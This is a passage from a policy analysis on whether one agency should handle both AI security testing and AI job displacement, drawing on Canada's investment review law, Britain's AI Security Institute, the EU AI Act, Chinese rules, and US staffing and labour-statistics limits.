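The comparison is partly unfair to a jobs test for AI, because a tariff can remain in force for years, while a government might delay a model for only a few months and do less damage. But Commerce had almost nine months to investigate and years of data on steel production and employment, which an AI tester would lack, and it still produced a policy that probably reduced employment.

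### Canada's two tests in one law

The Investment Canada Act is the best older example of one law with separate parts. *The foreign investment review process in Canada* (2011) quotes the Act's purpose clause, which combines encouraging "employment opportunities" with reviewing investments that could harm national security. The Act has a different test for each purpose.

Under the economic test, the Minister of Industry decides whether a foreign takeover is likely to be of "net benefit" to Canada. The first factor in Justice Canada's *Investment Canada Act* (1985) is the effect on economic activity, including "the effect on employment". Investors usually get approval by making binding promises, called undertakings, about matters such as jobs and capital spending. The test covers only direct purchases of Canadian businesses above certain values. The security test covers a much broader set of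 investments, as Wolters Kluwer's *Canadian Foreign Investment Law* explains, and under it the Cabinet can block a deal or order a company to sell or close a business.

The security test is now used far more often than the net-benefit test, which covers jobs. In the year to March 2023, according to the Government of Canada (2023), security and intelligence agencies looked at all 1,010 filings, while the minister approved five investments as a net benefit. The government ordered full security reviews of 22 investments. Ten of these needed no further action, investors withdrew eight, the government ordered three investors to sell the business, and one case was still open. Fasken (2026) reports 1,138 filings and ten net-benefit approvals in the year to March 2025. In both years, fewer than one in a hundred filings led to a net-benefit approval.

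This apparent case of the neglect that Biber predicts has a simpler explanation. Parliament raised the value at which the economic test applies because it wanted more foreign investment, and officials cannot apply the test to deals that the law exempts. The law firm Blakes' *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026) still calls the economic test important for large acquisitions, while describing a shift towards security.

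Promises about jobs have also been hard to enforce. When U.S. Steel bought the Canadian company Stelco in 2007, it promised to employ an average of 3,105 people there for three years. Demand collapsed in the financial crisis, and the company shut most of its Canadian operations. The government took it to court and settled in 2011 for new promises on production and investment, after the layoffs that the original promise was supposed to prevent had already happened.

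The two tests can also conflict. In November 2024 the Cabinet ordered the video company TikTok to close its Canadian business on security grounds, and TikTok said this would destroy hundreds of jobs. The security test does not involve weighing a risk against jobs. In March 2026, after a further review, the government allowed the business to continue in return for new binding undertakings, according to *National security decisions*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED).

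Under Canada's law, one minister administers two separate tests. Congress could copy that structure for AI, with one trigger for dangerous capabilities and another for effects on employment. The content of the economic test is much harder to copy, because the developer of a bookkeeping model cannot say how many bookkeepers its customers will employ next year, whereas the buyer of a steel mill can say how many people will work there.

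### Britain, the European Union and China

Foreign governments that regulate or test AI have mostly kept job displacement out of their security rules. Britain has done so by creating separate offices. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests advanced models, but the government gave it no legal power to stop a release when setting it up, so, like CAISI, it has depended on developers' cooperation.

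The British mandate is wider than the American order, which focuses on hacking. It also covers fraud, such as a criminal impersonating a pensioner's grandson, but it does not make the institute responsible for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on the labour market and advise on policy, with help from business and trade unions. Her department also houses the AI Security Institute, so Britain has the two kinds of expertise close together in government without making one office responsible for both. As an adviser, the Future of Work Unit can recommend better benefits or training but cannot provide them.

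The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both powerful models and employment in a single regulation. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

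The employment rules cover different products, and mostly different regulators will enforce them. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor performance. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system on them. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models.

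These rules largely do not cover job displacement. An AI system is high-risk if a company uses it to choose which of its bookkeepers to dismiss, but generally not if the company dismisses all of them because the system now keeps the books. Older European law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, whether or not AI is the reason.

The Act's definition of systemic risk from powerful models seems wide enough to cover mass unemployment, because it includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". But developers who sign the code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 must always assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They are also asked to look for others, so a developer could study job losses, but the code sets no threshold at which those losses would become unacceptable.

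The two sets of rules are also being introduced at different speeds. The employment duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2, 2027. The rules for powerful models kept their dates. Putting both sets of rules in one law did not prevent one from being delayed without the other, although in this case the employment rules need standards for many kinds of software and the model rules cover only a few developers.

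China has separate rules too. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing does not require them to forecast job losses. The assessments deal largely with political and other prohibited content, so China defines security differently from the United States.

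Chinese labour authorities have dealt with displacement through employment law. In a case that Beijing officials published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a map-data collector because AI would take over his work. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that adopting AI was the company's own choice and not the kind of unforeseeable change that allows an employer to end a contract. This approach puts the cost of displacement on the employer who causes it, without requiring anyone to test the model. However, it protects only people who already have contracts, and it may make employers slower to hire.

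### Staff, clearances and data

The strongest practical reason for a single American agency is that the government has few people who understand frontier AI. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. CAISI had up to $10 million for 2026 to cover salaries, computing and equipment. Even if all of it went on staff, it would pay for only 40 people at $250,000 each, including related costs. Two agencies each building a team of model testers would compete for the same applicants.

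The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Merging agencies would not add experts, but it could stop the government from paying for the same skill twice. Lending staff between agencies, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have allowed, could do the same.

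Security clearances make a full merger less attractive. Much of the testing under Order 14409 is classified, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. People who are not American citizens generally cannot get one, which excludes many AI researchers and economists. A combined agency might need clearances for staff who only study hiring, or it might have to divide its offices into classified and open parts, which would recreate much of the separation the merger was meant to remove. Without a merger, the Labor Department could manage with a few cleared employees who read the test results and pass on whatever officials can declassify.

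Federal confidentiality law protects labour statistics differently. Data that companies give to the Bureau of Labor Statistics for purely statistical purposes cannot be used as evidence against them without their consent, and officials who knowingly disclose it can go to prison. A company might be less candid about replacing its clerks if the agency asking could also delay the AI model it wants to buy. Congress could bar the two parts of a combined agency from sharing this data, but companies would have to trust that the bar would hold.

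They would also have to trust the statistics. In August 2025 Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak employment figures, and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged. So a separate agency does not guarantee independence. But a statistician's superior in a security agency would have another reason to delay or classify bad news.

The bureau also has problems with resources. In 2025 it stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it lacked the staff and money. That autumn's government shutdown prevented it from conducting the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

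Even in normal months, the household survey is too small to track most occupations closely. It samples about 60,000 households, and the share that respond fell from about 90 per cent in 2013 to below 70 per cent in 2025. The households that respond include roughly 50,000 people with jobs. About one American worker in 430 is a paralegal, so the survey reaches only about 115 of them. If a tenth of paralegals lost their jobs, the number in the survey would fall by about 12, a change that chance alone could easily produce from one sample to another.

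Adding occupations to employers' wage records, as Liya Palagashvili proposes, would help more than a larger survey because statisticians could then follow almost all paralegals instead of about 115. States would have to change their computer systems and employers would have to change their payroll reports, which would cost money and probably take several years.
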